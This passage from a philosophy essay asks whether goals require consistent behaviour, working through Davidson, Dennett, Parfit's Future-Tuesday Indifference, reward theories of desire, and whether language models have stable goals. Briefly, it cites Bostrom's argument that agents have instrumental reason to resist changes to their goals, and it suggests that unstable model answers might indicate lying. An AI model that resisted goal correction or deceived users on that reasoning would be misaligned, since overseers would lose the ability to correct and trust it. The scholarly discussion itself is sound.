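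Brown is a good counterexample to the idea that agents have the desires they ought to have, but not to means-end consistency, since he wants a spider, believes that he must go to the desert to find one, and goes. Stich's reply to Dennett also leaves means-end consistency unchallenged. Dennett had suggested that natural selection gives us reason to expect creatures to be largely rational, and Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that once fell ill after eating a berry may do best to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless. Its belief that they are all poisonous is then false, but avoiding them still makes sense as a means to staying well. A critic of the consistency condition needs examples of agents who fail to act on their own ends and beliefs.

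### What replaces full consistency

Stich uses the interpreter's own mind as the standard instead of the ideal. On his account, to say that a man believes it will rain is to say that he is in an inner state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say sincerely, "It will rain". The similarity includes the inferences the state enters into. Stich develops this account for belief, but it extends naturally to goals. On this approach, a man wants to catch a train if he is in a state sufficiently like the one that would make the speaker hurry, check the time and curse a red light.

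This explains why some failures matter more than others. Stich describes Oscar, a safety engineer whose data logically implied that an explosion was likely. Nobody could have known this, because the proof needed a theorem that a mathematician discovered six months later. Oscar failed to believe a consequence of his beliefs, but this does not seem strange. Otto, a junior official, had memorised the instruction to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. If he said that he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, people would suspect a hidden motive, because they cannot imagine failing in that way.

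Grandy (1973), in *Reference, meaning, and belief*, had already proposed a similar standard for translation, the principle of humanity. It requires an interpreter to make the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as much like the interpreter's own as possible. The interpreter will sometimes attribute a false belief to the person because anyone in their position would have made the same mistake. By contrast, the earliest principle of charity, which Siantonas (2023) traces to the philosopher N. L. Wilson, requires the interpreter to read a name in whatever way makes the largest number of a speaker's statements true.

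In Grandy's example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. In front of him, a man who is not a philosopher is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter who simply maximised truth would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden. But suppose Paul wants to meet a philosopher and walks up to the man with the water. The interpreter can make sense of this only by allowing that Paul is mistaken about who that man is. Lewis's version of charity is already close to this, since it allows Karl the mistakes that his life would lead anyone to make.

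A standard based on similarity depends on who is using it. Two interpreters who think differently could disagree about whether a stranger has a certain goal, and nothing further would settle who was right. Stich accepts this for ordinary practice, which he says doesn't extend to exotic or insane minds. That is a plausible account of how people talk about goals, but it seems wrong about what having a goal is, because a creature that planned its hunts in a way no human could follow would still be hunting something.

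The philosopher Christopher Cherniak avoids this difficulty by lowering the requirement without taking anyone as the model. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he proposes that an agent with particular beliefs and desires would do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that seem appropriate given them. He also proposes that the agent would draw some of the appropriate inferences and sometimes remove inconsistencies in its beliefs.

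His main argument is that agents have limited time and memory. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, summarises it as the claim that traditional theories of rationality describe idealisations that finite agents cannot reach. For example, a complete truth table for checking whether 50 independent statements can all be true together needs 2<sup>50</sup> rows, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Someone who checked a million rows a second would need about 36 years, and adding one more statement would double the time. People have far more than 50 beliefs, so nobody has ever checked all of theirs in this way.

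Cherniak also suggests that people could differ in which inferences they find easy. Some might immediately see consequences that take us years to prove, but struggle with ones we find obvious. Stich later used the same idea to deny that all thinkers must share some basic set of inferences. Ludwig replies on Davidson's behalf that these people would not have to be massively inconsistent, so they could still be largely rational. He also doubts that the story makes sense. Someone who could not see that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is wet" would not seem to have our concept of "and", and so could not use it in harder proofs. Ludwig's reply is convincing about the simplest inferences, but it doesn't answer most of Cherniak's case, because an agent can grasp every simple step and still never combine two of its beliefs.

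Lisa Bortolotti goes further in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. They usually have poor evidence for this and hold to it despite what their families tell them. Many also do not search for the missing person or call the police, as one would expect of someone who believed it. Some philosophers conclude that they do not really believe what they say. Bortolotti argues that they can believe it, because ordinary superstitions and prejudices have the same faults to a lesser degree, and nobody doubts that those are beliefs. Instead of rationality, she requires only that behaviour be intelligible in terms of what the person thinks and wants. An interpreter may start by expecting rationality as a rule of thumb, but can revise that expectation for a particular person.

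Dennett says that with some insane people we give up the intentional stance and fall back on what we have learned about their patterns of response. But a wife whose husband takes her for an impostor does not give up the stance completely. She may expect him to lock the bedroom door because he is afraid of her, and to telephone his sister because he trusts his sister. She can no longer predict him in one area, but she still can in nearly all others. This supports Bortolotti's claim that we can interpret people despite a good deal of irrationality, though Davidson would add that we can do so because the rest of the husband's conduct still makes sense.

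### Weakness of will, forgotten errands and divided beliefs

In another of Stich's examples, Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives. At the checkout he stares at a chocolate bar for a minute, then buys it and gobbles it down. Does he really have the goal of avoiding hives?

If we knew only about the purchase, we might say that Smith cares more about chocolate than about hives, which would make his action consistent. Dennett recommends this kind of adjustment when he tells interpreters to reconsider how much an agent's various goals matter to it. But suppose that Smith normally chooses a till with no sweets beside it, asks his wife to keep chocolate out of the house, and is furious with himself after the purchase. Then no single weighting of his goals explains both his precautions and his purchase. He has acted against his own judgement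 about what was best, which philosophers call weakness of will.

Davidson discussed such cases in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). Smith has a reason to eat the chocolate, which is that it tastes good, so an interpreter can still see the action as intentional. But he has no reason to ignore his own conclusion that, all things considered, he should leave it on the shelf. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson later explained this by dividing the mind into parts, each fairly coherent. A desire in one part can cause something in another part without being a reason for it, much as one person can influence another without giving him a reason.

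Smith's case is simpler on the weaker views. Cherniak requires only that Smith take some of the appropriate steps to avoid hives, and Smith's precautions meet that requirement. Grandy and Stich can point out that most interpreters have done something similar. Davidson may well be right that the mind is divided, but this claim needs evidence apart from the lapse it explains. Otherwise an interpreter could make any agent count as consistent by adding parts to its mind as needed.

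Forgetting raises a different problem, because the agent is not acting on any competing desire. A man plans to buy milk on his way home. He knows that he has to stop at the shop, but he drives past it thinking about work. When he opens his front door, he groans and goes back to the car. Nothing he did as he drove past the shop showed that he wanted milk. An observer can still attribute the goal to him because he groaned and went back to the car, and because he would have stopped if a passenger had reminded him.

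Cherniak would say that people cannot keep all their plans in mind at once, so a creature that never overlooked any of them would not be human. Dennett agrees that we predict such lapses all the time. For example, one chess player may tell another that their opponent will forget about a knight as soon as the queen moves. Dennett regards these predictions as loose generalisations, and thinks that a rigorous version would have to refer to how the player's memory works. That may be the right way to explain why the opponent forgets the knight, but it does not count against the claim that he is trying to win, and the prediction would be pointless if he were not. Davidson can accept all this too, since we can recognise the man's lapse as forgetting only because his other actions show that he wanted milk.

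In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis used himself as an example of divided beliefs. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis suggested that they belonged to separate fragments of his thinking, which guided him in different situations and never all at once.

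Suppose Lewis had wanted to reach a house to the north. He would have set off at right angles to the street if he started there, but along the railway if he started from the railway. Since the street and the railway are parallel, at least one of these routes would have taken him in the wrong direction. The better explanation of his behavior is that he had one destination and two maps, though an observer who assumed that he had a single consistent map might conclude that he wanted to go to different places. Lewis, who connected desire with rational choice, was therefore willing to require consistency only within each fragment.

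None of these cases refutes the view that having goals requires *broad* consistency. Smith, Lewis and the forgetful driver are each consistent over some stretch of time or in some part of their thinking, and their lapses are exceptions. Someone whose aims conflicted every week for her whole life would be harder to describe this way.

### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He chooses a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, however, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this pattern Future-Tuesday Indifference.

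Parfit rules out any belief that might explain the man's preference. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit concludes that the preference is irrational, because the fact that agony will occur on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Whether the preference is irrational is a separate question from whether the man has goals and what they are.

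The philosopher Sharon Street examined how such a person would live through the story of Hortense, which Petersen (2016) retells in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Hortense books painful operations without anaesthetic for Tuesdays to save a little money. She knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. This is difficult to arrange because on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan. She could instead give up and book the operation with anaesthetic.

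Her choice may depend on the price. Suppose the anaesthetic costs £200. If the thugs charge £150, she saves £50 by hiring them. If they charge £300, she does better to pay for the anaesthetic, and an observer who saw only that choice would take her for an ordinary patient. The observer would have to see what she does when the thugs charge less than £200 to discover anything unusual about her goals.

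### One agent or several

Hortense might have a single, unchanging goal that includes a condition about the date. Odd conditions like this are fairly common. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. She could buy oranges on Friday and be glad on Saturday that she had, because her preferences on both days agree about what she should eat on Saturday.

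If Hortense had a fixed goal like this, she would go to her Tuesday operation willingly and would not need thugs. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, calls such an agent tenselessly Tuesday-indifferent, meaning that his preferences are the same every day of the week. Street had described one such agent, Indy, who feels pain on Tuesdays but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals.

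Chappell points out that Indy's detachment does not depend on knowing what day it is. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that pain no longer bothered him, and infer that it was Tuesday. Chappell contrasts him with an agent whose indifference depends on the thought "this is Tuesday". If that agent wrongly believed it was Wednesday, the pain would seem as terrible as ever. An observer could therefore tell the two apart by misleading them about the day.

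Chappell also proposes a test of Indy's top-level aim. Indy must choose whether a machine gives him intense suffering on a Tuesday or moderate suffering on a Wednesday. The machine ensures that the Tuesday experience feels exactly as it would on any other day, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. An agent who is truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, his top-level aim was to avoid distress all along, and he booked his operations on Tuesdays only because he did not expect them to distress him. Petersen interprets Indy in this second way. The test separates two aims that usually lead to the same choice, as does the chess position in which AlphaZero can win only by giving up its queen.

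Hortense fails the test for a fixed goal at the first step, because on Tuesday she tries to escape. Petersen thinks she seems instead to change her final goals twice a week. On this reading, her goals include avoiding pain on Tuesdays only while it is Tuesday. The best evidence for this would be if she regularly booked an operation on Monday, cancelled it on Tuesday and booked it again on Wednesday, so that an observer could predict her choice from the date alone.

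The thugs do not show that Hortense is two agents, because a single agent who foresees that her goals will change would also be expected to plot against her future self. Street describes Hortense as a person at war with herself, and Petersen argues that signs of such deep conflict are signs of more than one agent. Chappell says that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body each Tuesday. But Petersen also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that any agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its goals, because doing so makes its present goals more likely to be achieved. Ordinary people do this on a small scale when they ask a friend to hide their cigarettes, and we still regard each of them as one person.

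Evidence that Hortense is two lasting agents would have to show that each had its own plans. For example, she might hide money one Tuesday to bribe the thugs the next. But if she has the attitudes Parfit described, she will not do this. On a Tuesday she cares about that day's pain, but she doesn't care about the following Tuesday because it is in the future. There is therefore no continuing Tuesday agent. If we insisted on counting separate agents, we would need one for the rest of the week and a new one-day agent for every Tuesday.

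The supposed agents would also share nearly everything, including their memories and skills, and on both Monday and Tuesday Hortense wants to avoid pain on Wednesday. These facts favour the view that she is one agent whose goal changes. The case for this view would be weaker if she could not remember on Wednesday what she had done on Tuesday, or if she refused to pay debts she had run up the day before. Street's version already gives some support to the view that there are several agents, since Hortense does not regard her Tuesday self as "just as much her", whereas Parfit's man does regard his Tuesday self as just as much him.

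Some of the disagreement may be about how to count agents. Bostrom suggests that for software agents, which might copy themselves or exchange memories, it could be more useful to count by shared goals than by bodies. If we counted people that way, anyone whose final goals changed completely would be a new agent by definition, and observing Hortense couldn't help answer the question. A religious convert would also be a new agent, which is a serious drawback of making every agent consistent this way.

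On any of these readings, Hortense has goals. On Monday she wants to save money, believes she must stop herself from cancelling, and hires the thugs, which is an elaborate form of means-end consistency. On Tuesday she wants to avoid pain and runs away from them. Her attitudes are inconsistent only across the two days. If having a goal required consistency over a lifetime, she would have no goals about her operations, which is hard to believe given how determinedly she acts. So the interpretationist should require consistency over shorter periods.

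Even with that concession, the condition still excludes some agents. In the version where Ruth's conduct has no pattern, she too acts differently from day to day. An interpreter could say that her goals change every midnight, but could not predict what they would change to, and she never takes several steps towards the same end on any one day. Hortense's goals, by contrast, change on a schedule, and between changes she makes plans and carries them out.

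### What the weaker views still require

Suppose someone claims that Peter wants to play the cello. Peter has never looked for a teacher. When a neighbour offers him a cello and free lessons, he declines, though he has plenty of time and nothing he would rather do. He would not pick up a cello if there were one in his room, and he would not be pleased to discover that he could play it.

Cherniak can accept that Peter neglects most of the means to an end, but Peter must take at least some appropriate actions. For Stich, Peter's state would have to be similar to the one that would lead the speaker to look for a cello, and a state that would lead to nothing of the kind is not similar enough. Grandy's interpreter could not connect this desire with Peter's behaviour in any way she recognised from her own life. Bortolotti would allow Peter to be very irrational about music, but the desire would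 have to help make sense of something he did, thought or felt.

All four could give a different answer if Peter were in prison and no one would let him have a cello. His days might then look exactly like those of a prisoner with no interest in music. But unlike that prisoner, he would start to play if a guard brought him a cello.

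## The view that goals are internal states

A prisoner who would play a cello if a guard brought him one can at least use his hands. Suppose instead that a stroke has left a woman called Miriam awake and alert but unable to move, speak or even blink. Rain is blowing in on her through a window. She surely wants someone to close it, even though nothing a visitor could bring would lead her to act, and her body lies just as it would if she liked the rain.

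Realists about desire hold that a desire is a state inside the agent, so Miriam's desire is in her brain, whatever her muscles can do. On this view, consistent behaviour is good evidence for a desire, but either can exist without the other. Realists disagree among themselves about what makes an internal state a desire.

### Prediction without rationality

Fodor and Lepore argue for realism mainly by attacking Dennett's reasons for treating agents as rational. Dennett had argued that an interpreter must assume that a creature believes what follows from its beliefs. Otherwise she could never rule out its doing something utterly stupid, and her attributions would predict nothing. Fodor and Lepore answer that attributing beliefs would have some predictive value even if people drew an obvious conclusion only, say, 87 per cent of the time. Errors do add up over a long plan. If a plan took five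 steps, each with an independent 87 per cent chance of going right, the agent would complete it only about half the time (0.87<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.50), but an observer who guessed what the agent would do would usually be right far less often.

Some predictions do not assume that the agent is rational. A chess player who keeps falling for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, will probably fall for the next one. His opponent can rely on this without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Similarly, someone waiting for the morning paper needs to know only that the newsboy intends to deliver it and that people reliably do what they intend, not whether delivering papers is the best use of his time. Fodor and Lepore conclude that if laws connect mental states with one another and with behaviour, an observer can use those laws whether or not the transitions they describe are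 rational.

The newsboy is a better example against decision theory than against means-end consistency. He has to get up, load his bag and follow his route to deliver the papers, and people would not reliably do what they intend if they generally ignored the means. So the customer still relies on a fit between ends and means. But she can treat this fit as a general fact about people, like the fact that the moon looks larger to them near the horizon, whereas Davidson thinks it is part of what makes someone an agent.

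An interpretationist could argue that, by definition, nothing counts as a belief unless the creature's beliefs are mostly true. Fodor and Lepore reply that people might then have "shmeliefs", which work exactly as beliefs do but need not be mostly true. The same reply can be made about desires. Suppose a creature has internal states that represent food and warmth and push it towards them, but so erratically that nobody would call the states desires. A psychologist would still want to study them. To rule them out, an interpretationist would have to show that such states could not represent food or warmth at all.

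This is a good reply to Lewis's argument from the meaning of "desire". But it does not support counting a state as a goal if that state pushes the creature towards nothing, because shmeliefs have the same effects as beliefs.

### What desires do and what they are for

Functionalists identify a desire with an internal state that has enough of a desire's usual effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Lewis as a functionalist and contrasts functionalists with interpretationists such as Davidson, who treat a desire as a state of the whole creature. Miriam's state cannot make her act, but it has other usual effects. She finds the rain unpleasant, and her attention goes to any footsteps in the corridor. She also wants the nurse to come in, because the nurse would close the window. Her desires therefore fit together as means and end, even though she can't act on them.

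Someone who defines desire purely by action could reply that Miriam would close the window if she were able to. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns that such replies can become empty. If the conditions for a disposition are broad enough, anyone with a desire is disposed to satisfy it, because people would bring about what they want if they could. The claim about Miriam does have some content, because a surgeon could repair the damage and see whether she got up.

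Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the local weather. They have never been able to do anything, and this is not because of damage that could be repaired. Strawson thinks they can still want sunshine, and he ties desire to pleasure instead of action. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the example refutes the view that wanting is a disposition to act, but doubts that Strawson has argued for the link with pleasure.

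Another approach explains desires by their function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that desires have the function of producing actions that satisfy them. As she points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a device cannot always perform its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin because natural selection favoured such glands for doing so. Likewise, Miriam's desire has the function of getting the window closed, although the stroke prevents this. Evolution did not select a desire about this particular window, but on Millikan's view a new state can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Fred Dretske holds that learning can also give states functions.

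This approach also explains why some dispositions are not desires. A nervous tennis player may believe that a certain serve will produce a double fault, and the belief may make him serve that way. He does not want to double-fault, and his belief does not have the function of making him do so.

However, the Weather Watchers pose a harder problem for Millikan than Miriam does. If none of their ancestors ever acted, selection could not have favoured any of their states for producing action. Her account therefore seems to imply that they have no desires, even if they long for the sun.

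### Desire and reward learning

Timothy Schroeder's theory does not require any capacity to act. He and Nomy Arpaly hold that to desire something intrinsically, or for its own sake, is "to constitute" it "as a reward". Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that "reward" here is a technical term for whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The brain's reward system predicts how much reward is coming and compares that with how much arrives. If more arrives than predicted, the system raises the value it gives to whatever brought the reward.

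Suppose Miriam's reward system predicts a value of 2 from a nurse's visit, and the visit turns out to be worth 5 because the nurse closes the window. The error is 5 − 2 = 3. If the system corrects its prediction by a fifth of the error, it will predict 2.6 next time. Since people keep their desires while they sleep, Schroeder identifies Miriam's desire with the standing organisation that would produce the brief error signal, not with the signal itself.

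On Schroeder's theory, desire neither requires consistent behaviour nor follows from it. A creature that could neither move nor feel could want sunny days if it represented them and learned from them in the right way. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. An action-based theory implies that he wants the radios on, but on Schroeder's theory he does only if turning them on drives this kind of learning.

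Addiction is a more realistic test. Someone addicted to a drug may lie, borrow money and cross a city to get it, all as means to one end. But there is evidence that addicts' reward systems keep predicting more reward than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that addiction distorts a prediction, and that the resulting behaviour does not come from the addict's intrinsic desires. Pober argues for linking desires to these predictions instead, so that the addict really does want the drug. He describes Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted that taste all along, because her reward system was already set up to respond to it. Pober's version is more plausible here, partly because it links desire to the predictions that motivate people to go and get things.

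The review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies a weak point in his argument. He reasons that learning theory reveals what reward is, and that a reward is something one wanted, so learning theory also reveals what desire is. This works only if "reward" means the same thing in the laboratory as in ordinary speech. The theory may be right about what causes human desires without showing that nothing else could be a desire.

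### Consistent behaviour without a goal state

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses Dennett's story of a designer who complained that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because it told opponents they could expect to chase the queen around the board, but nothing in the program expressed such a rule. Cummins describes two ways this could happen. The program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when it found no other move aggressive enough, which would be common in the opening. Or good opponents might regularly force the queen out, in which case Cummins attributes the goal of early deployment to the opponents.

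Even a program with an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early need not believe that it should. It may just execute the instruction without representing it in a form that it could reason about. A realist can likewise say that the program need not want to bring the queen out early.

Cummins also imagines directions to his house that rely on turns and parked cars. Suppose a robot follows them every evening, taking two lefts and a right and then going to the door opposite the blue station wagon. An observer might conclude that it wants to reach the house. One evening the car's owner parks elsewhere, and the robot stops at a delicatessen and does not look for the house. An interpretationist would now also deny that the robot wants to reach the house, so this example does not distinguish the two views.

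Dennett's account and realism differ on a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the machine as holding intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database. Suppose its replies always steer the customer towards buying a sofa, whatever the customer says. Dennett's account seems to imply that the machine wants to sell the sofa, because we can predict its replies very well by attributing that goal to it. A realist denies this, because no state inside the machine stands for the sale or helps to select the replies that lead to it.

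The realist's answer seems right, partly because whoever filled the database must have done the planning. The example can test only our concepts, because nobody could build the machine. If each of the customer's remarks could take just 1,000 forms, the database would need about 10<sup>30</sup> entries to cover a conversation with ten remarks.

### How much stability language models need

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that language models have internal representations but leave open whether they have robust dispositions to act. Part of their evidence for representations comes from a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, but what they found resembles a belief about the board more than a desire to win.

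Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents suggestive evidence of the relevant dispositions, because they break an objective into sub-goals and try again when a plan fails. But users set the agents' objectives, each session starts without memories of the last, and the behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions. The first two objections seem weak, since a taxi driver has the goal of reaching a destination her passenger chose, and a man with severe amnesia can still want breakfast. The third is more serious, because the parts of a patchwork might serve no common aim.

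They regard instability as "potentially the most serious threat". A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as taking various means to one goal. They require its outputs to be stable enough that promoting goals is the best explanation of them, but set no threshold. They offer two possible replies, which imply quite different standards.

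One reply treats each session as a separate agent. A session that plays chess then has to pursue winning only until the conversation ends, even if another session prefers poetry. A system could still fail this low standard. If a passing remark about the weather made the model start giving away its pieces, that session would lack a stable aim.

The other reply is that the model has a single goal, such as pleasing the user, in all the sessions. This requires the goal to stay the same across conversations, though what the model says can vary. Almost any answer could count as an attempt to please someone, so a researcher would have to specify in advance what would please a particular user. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that unstable answers might then be evidence of lying. Such answers could equally come from divided information, as in Lewis's example of the two maps of Princeton.

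Realists also face the problem. Goldstein and Levinstein think the realist's task is easier, since researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But they doubt that a representation could count as a belief if it did not stably guide behaviour across different prompts, and the same doubt applies to desires.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to settle such questions alone. Many of these methods use a probe, a small separate program trained to read a feature from a model's internal activity. Millière and Buckner report that probes for truth did worse than chance when tested on negations of the original statements. Friedman and Duede accept that later work has overcome many such failures, but they think a deeper problem remains.

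Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, because the difference lies in how a state varies across situations. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it, and her reasoning in court may look the same either way. An observer would have to see how she acts outside court, such as whether she would trust the client with her own money. An internal state that represented winning at chess would raise a similar problem, since it might represent the model's own goal or its opponent's.

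Friedman and Duede find the same ambiguity in a study of intentions. A model writing a rhyming couplet seemed to settle on "hat" as the last word, yet "cat" also influenced the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment that comes with a human intention. But Friedman and Duede point out that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves them a good fallback.

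They therefore recommend tests across many situations that a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the feature. This is a strong objection to relying on probes alone, but it does not refute realism, because a realist can agree that researchers need behaviour to find out what an internal state does. Behavioural tests also would not help with Miriam, whose desire produces no behaviour.

### A state that never guides the choice of means

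An internal state that never guides the choice of means can still be a goal, depending on why it never does. Peter is in prison and has had no opportunity to act, and Miriam's body does not respond. Both have states that would guide their choices if someone removed the obstacle, so both can have goals.

Suppose that, after a brain injury, a man longs to see his daughter and knows that a phone call would bring her, but never feels moved to pick up the phone beside him. On Millikan's account, he can still have the goal of seeing her, because his desire has the function of leading him to call. But a kind of state that had not guided action for many generations could lose its function, just as emus' wings have lost the function of flight.

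A state that guides nothing has a much weaker claim to being a goal. Millière and Buckner explain that, on standard theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it and the system uses that information. Researchers can test whether a system uses information by erasing it. When they erased a language model's record of whether a noun was singular or plural, its verbs agreed with their subjects less reliably. Suppose a chess program contained a pattern that perfectly tracked whether the program was winning, but erasing the pattern never changed a move or anything the program learned. Researchers could use the pattern to tell whether the program was winning, but it would not be the program's goal.

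The Weather Watchers fall in between. Their longing for sunshine affects what they feel and attend to, and this may be enough for a desire. People also wish they had never been born, though no means could bring that about. But a goal needs some connection to what the agent does or would do, and a state without that connection is at most a wish.

Realists can therefore require some link between a goal and the means to it without requiring all the agent's aims to fit together. Even in the week when Ruth's conduct had no pattern, she could have had a goal. If a state that represented feeding the birds led her to crumble the bread on Tuesday because she believed that birds eat it, then feeding them was her goal that day.

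## Whether consistency justifies a desire

Ruth wanted to crumble the bread because she wanted to feed the birds, but she may have had no good reason to want either. Attitudes can fit together perfectly and still be badly supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of astrology. People who call belief in astrology irrational usually mean that the evidence is against it, and they need not think that all believers are inconsistent. Structural rationality is the fit among someone's attitudes, while substantive rationality is how well those attitudes respond to the evidence and to what is worth wanting.

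### The requirement to want the means

Philosophers have written a great deal about the structural rationality of beliefs and intentions, but little about that of desires. Gregory (2025), in *Structural Rationality in Desire*, tries to fill the gap, starting from a simple requirement:

- Rationality requires of a person that, if she desires E and believes that M is a means to it, she also desires M.

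Consistency requires a man who wants a beer and believes that the pub sells it to want to go to the pub. A friend can apply this requirement knowing only what he wants and believes, without knowing whether the pub is open. If he doesn't want to go, she can agree that he is being inconsistent even if she thinks nobody should drink.

The usual requirements on intention, such as the philosopher John Broome's, are narrower than a requirement on desire, because they cover only means that the agent believes she has to intend. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) retells Broome's example of a traveller who intends to fly to Venice and has to be awake at six. Her neighbour's donkey wakes her at six every morning, so she doesn't need to intend to wake then. But she should still want to wake at six, and want the donkey to bray. A requirement on desire covers things that merely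 happen to a person, as well as means that would help but aren't necessary.

Gregory's requirement also demands less of the agent. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, denies that people are required to take the necessary means to ends they merely happen to desire. Gregory's requirement is compatible with this, since a man who wants to go to the pub may still stay at home because he wants an early night more.

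Desires may also conflict where intentions may not, as with Bratman's basketball game and his paper, and sometimes they should. If a woman can save only one of two strangers, she should want to save each of them, and it would be odd if she stopped caring about the one she could not reach. Núñez proposes that a rational agent does not intend one thing while believing that intending it would prevent something else she intends. Bratman's video-game player satisfies this rule when he tries for both targets, because he may well miss either. If the first target were so easy that he was sure to hit it, intending to hit it would amount to deciding not to hit the second, though he could still wish that he could hit both.

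Conflicting desires are harmless because there can be a reason to want each of two incompatible things. But an agent who doesn't want a known means to something she desires is ignoring what is, in her own view, a reason to want it.

### Giving up the end

Suppose a man wants to hurt his wife and believes that hiding her medicine would do it. If the consistency requirement implied that he ought to want to hide the medicine, his vicious desire would justify a second desire, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

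The usual reply is that the requirement has wide scope, which means that it applies to the whole combination of attitudes:

- **Narrow scope:** if you desire E and believe that M is a means to E, then you are required to desire M.
- **Wide scope:** you are required not to combine desiring E, believing that M is a means to E, and failing to desire M.

On the wide-scope reading, the man can comply by ceasing to want to hurt his wife. Unfortunately, he can also comply by persuading himself that going without her medicine wouldn't harm her. Bratman's requirement on intention rules this out by holding the agent's beliefs fixed, so the agent must either intend the means or give up the end.

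A harder case is a man who cannot stop wanting to hurt his wife. If his beliefs are fixed too, he can be consistent only by wanting to hide the medicine, and bootstrapping seems to return. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* argues that three serious objections to the approach rest on an assumption about the reasons that support the requirement, and defends a version without that assumption. For desires, the wide-scope theorist can answer more simply that the man does better to stay inconsistent, because wanting to hide the medicine would be a worse fault than inconsistency.

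*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals. Although abandoning a goal rarely helps to achieve it, someone who does so is not neglecting the means to any goal she still has. This seems right about the moment of giving up. But before then she still has the goal, and if she foresees losing it, she has the same reason to want to prevent the loss as Hortense had to want her thugs.

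### Which means a person has to want

Gregory applies the requirement only to someone who is attending to the fact that M is a means to something she wants. Without this restriction, anyone who wanted slightly shorter fingernails would have to want to use a chainsaw on them, since she knows, if she thinks about it, that a chainsaw would shorten them. Attention has to be a condition for the requirement to apply, because otherwise a person could comply just by thinking about something else. Gregory rejects a stricter limit, which would cover only means that might affect what the person goes on to intend. Under that limit, Miriam could want the window closed and rationally not care whether the nurse came in, because she can do nothing about either.

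Some means are immoral. Suppose a man wants a larger house and thinks he would inherit enough money for one if his father died. Gregory accepts that the man is required to want his father's death, but adds that this desire should be extremely weak compared with his desires against it. But on a natural view that Gregory mentions and leaves open, the desire for a means should be as strong as the desire for the end multiplied by the probability that the means will work. If the man's desire for the house has a strength of 10 and the inheritance has a 0.9 probability of paying for it, his desire for his father's death should have a strength of 9. His love for his father may outweigh that many times over, but most people would expect a decent son to have no such desire.

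A better answer may be that his father's death is not a means to what he wants. O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, argues that what counts as a means depends on what the agent sees as good about the end. If the man sees a larger house as somewhere for his family to be happy together, buying it with his murdered father's money would not achieve that.

A means to a means can also defeat the original end, as Kenny's giant loaf did. In Gregory's example, someone wants money only to be happy and considers a well-paid job that would make him miserable. Gregory therefore holds that only final ends generate the requirement. The requirement still covers longer chains when every step helps to achieve the final end. A cook who needs milk for a sauce and the sauce for a lasagne should want the milk, because it helps her to get dinner.

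Even this version of the requirement should cover only means that make the end more likely to be achieved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve her pain. A second drug would cancel the effect of the first, then combine with it to form a third drug that would also relieve the pain. Giving the second drug would help to cause the relief, but the patient would be just as well off without it, so the doctor has no reason to want to give it.

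### A desire that outlives its reason

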